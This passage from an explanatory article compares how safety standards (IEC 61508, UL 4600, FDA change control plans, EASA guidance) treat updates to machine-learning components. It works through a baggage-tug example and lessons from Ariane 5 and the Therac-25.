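The ISO clause leaves a little more room for changes. The worked example in ISO (2012), a guideline from the previous edition, defines the component that the maker wants credit for, then analyses changes, and then turns to the target values. A maker that has altered the component since collecting the hours has to show that the record still applies. It might manage this for a circuit board whose production has moved to another factory, but it would need strong evidence for a new braking algorithm.

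UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, covers self-driving vehicles. Its third edition (2023) sets no minimum mileage. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the standard instead calls for a safety case that evolves over time.

Field data enter the safety case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. For example, a developer might claim that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one in 20,000 stopped school buses. If the cars do worse than that on the road, the claim is false even if nobody was hurt, and the developer must find out why. After an update, the developer must also work out which claims the change affects and check whether the evidence still supports them.

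Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for the UK's defence laboratory. In the template for updates, the developer argues that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. The template also lists and answers "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be wrong. For a retrained model, one defeater could be that the engineers had already used the test images to choose between candidate models.

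A safety case can cover every condition that a fly-fix-fly argument must meet, including the unseen failures that are hardest to bound. But the developer chooses the claims and thresholds, so its value as evidence depends heavily on how well the reviewers challenge them.

### Approving future changes in advance

Proven-in-use rules are a poor fit for learned models. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* warns that they can prevent developers from improving a model quickly by retraining it. The National Academies argue that some systems must be retrained. For example, a self-driving car will eventually meet a kind of vehicle that was not in its training data, and its developer will then have to collect examples, retrain the perception model and perhaps change how the car plans its path.

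The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, which became final in December 2024, tries to make this possible for medical devices that use AI. The maker submits a plan for future changes together with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The plan contains:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining an image-reading model to work with another brand of scanner
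- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The maker has to set the tests and pass marks in advance. It tests each new version on data kept out of training, and cannot release a version under the plan if that version misses a pass mark. The plan also covers how the maker will inform users and monitor the update in service.

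A version that follows the plan needs no new submission. Under the ordinary rules, any other change needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. For example, a maker with an approved plan for retraining a model that detects lung tumours could not use that plan to make the model detect broken ribs as well. A change to the plan itself will usually need review too.

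The plan requires new evidence for each version before release, unlike a proven-in-use rule. This checks for new faults more directly than an old service record does, but a pass mark based on the average score would still allow many negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The plan does little about failure types that appear in neither the test data nor the monitoring.

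European aviation guidance is more restrictive than the FDA guidance, which allows a plan to include updates that the device makes automatically. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) covers only models that have stopped learning by the time of approval. Under the EASA paper, the applicant collects data in service to check that the system remains safe. A retrained model is a change to the approved design and has to go through the aviation approval process for such changes. EASA proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

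### One update under two sets of rules

Suppose the maker of the airport's baggage tugs has 5,000 in service worldwide, which together work 12.5 million hours a year. The tugs have to meet SIL 2. The current release has run for 40 million hours without failing to brake for a person. In trials, however, engineers find that the tugs brake late for people who are crouching, so they retrain the detection model.

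The FDA does not regulate baggage tugs, but another regulator could copy its method. The table compares such a plan with the proven-in-use route in IEC 61508. It assumes that the plan requires the new model to detect every person in 30,000 unseen recordings, and that a tug has to brake for someone once every ten hours.

| | Proven in use under IEC 61508 | Change plan on the FDA's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
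| Do the 40 million hours count? | No, because the retrained model is a different component | They may inform the plan but cannot replace its tests |
| What must the new version show? | 30 million hours without a dangerous failure | No missed person in 30,000 recordings |
| How long does this take? | About 2.4 years with the whole fleet | Perhaps a few weeks |
| What failure rate does it support, with 95% confidence? | Below one in 10 million hours | Below one in 100,000 hours |
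| What if the tugs will also work among passengers? | The maker must analyse how the new conditions differ | The maker needs a fresh approval |

The plan would let airports use the better model more than two years earlier, but the evidence for its failure rate would be 100 times weaker. To match the IEC figure with recordings alone, the maker would need about three million, each of a separate encounter with a person.

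Tugs have to run the new model before it can qualify under the IEC route. The maker could collect those operating hours responsibly only if something else protected people in the meantime, such as the laser scanner that stops a tug whatever the model detects. Until the new model qualified, the old release would still have the better service record, even though engineers know it is worse at detecting crouching people. The maker would probably abandon proven in use for this update and try to show that it had developed the model under the standard's ordinary rules.

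### Weak records and the case for simple rules

All these rules depend on someone judging correctly that the old and new conditions are similar. That judgment was wrong for the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused a subsystem and its software from Ariane 4. According to Schäbe and Braband, the engineers also reduced testing because of a qualitative proven-in-use argument.

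Ariane 5 had much greater horizontal acceleration than Ariane 4. This produced a value too large for one of the software's data conversions, which the original engineers had left unprotected because they thought the value was physically limited. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the autopilot processed their diagnostic output as flight data.

This software had not needed a repair, so it would have passed a rule that only prohibited changes. It would have failed a requirement for enough hours, because even perfect performance on all 116 missions that Ariane 4 eventually flew, at about an hour each, would rule out only failure rates above one in 39 hours. But a longer record on Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem. IEC 61508 requires makers to analyse differences between the old and new conditions, but Analog Devices complains that it contains no guidance on which differences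 might matter.

The failure reports are often weak too. Mutuel and colleagues found that airlines do not always report how many hours a failed product had flown. Repair shops under pressure to return parts quickly may replace a whole set without finding out which one failed. Investigators usually cannot trace a reported problem further than "hardware", "software" or "system", so they cannot check whether the maker found the root cause.

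Besides unreported failures, Analog Devices points out that some shipped products may be in storage as spares. If a maker counts 30 million hours for SIL 2, but a fifth of its products were in storage and only half of all failures reached its records, the record is equivalent to only 12 million hours of fully reported use.

Specialists have also criticised the statistics in IEC 61508. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that the German national committee considered the criteria for software inappropriate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, called the guidance sparse and sometimes misleading. They wanted to improve statistical evaluation rather than abandon it, and the version they published at the end of that year (Littlewood and Ladkin, 2015) described it as an increasingly important technique.

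Schäbe and Braband defend the simple formula. They argue that although a program may contain many faults, each with its own complicated trigger, its failures combined will look roughly like random events at a constant rate if the faults are rare and independent and conditions stay the same. They therefore want standards to set a few minimum requirements and leave assessors to check that makers meet them. The operating conditions must be typical, and the maker must record every failure and all the time in use.

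Analog Devices similarly stresses that the standard is only a minimum. A maker can strengthen its case by describing how it developed the product, or by showing that ten customers have designed it into their systems. Each customer will have tested it separately, and together they will have exposed it to a wider range of inputs.

Schäbe and Braband's best example is the Therac-25, which they estimate had run for about 50,000 hours without a failure by the day before the first overdose. That is far short of even their lenient figure of 300,000 hours for SIL 1, so a proven-in-use claim would have failed under the rule before anyone was hurt. The estimate is generous because it counts each treatment as an hour of operation. If the machines worked eight-hour days, the total would be nearer 20,000 hours.

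The rule would have been less reliable once the overdoses began, because an assessor who relied on AECL's denials would have counted those treatments as failure-free operation.
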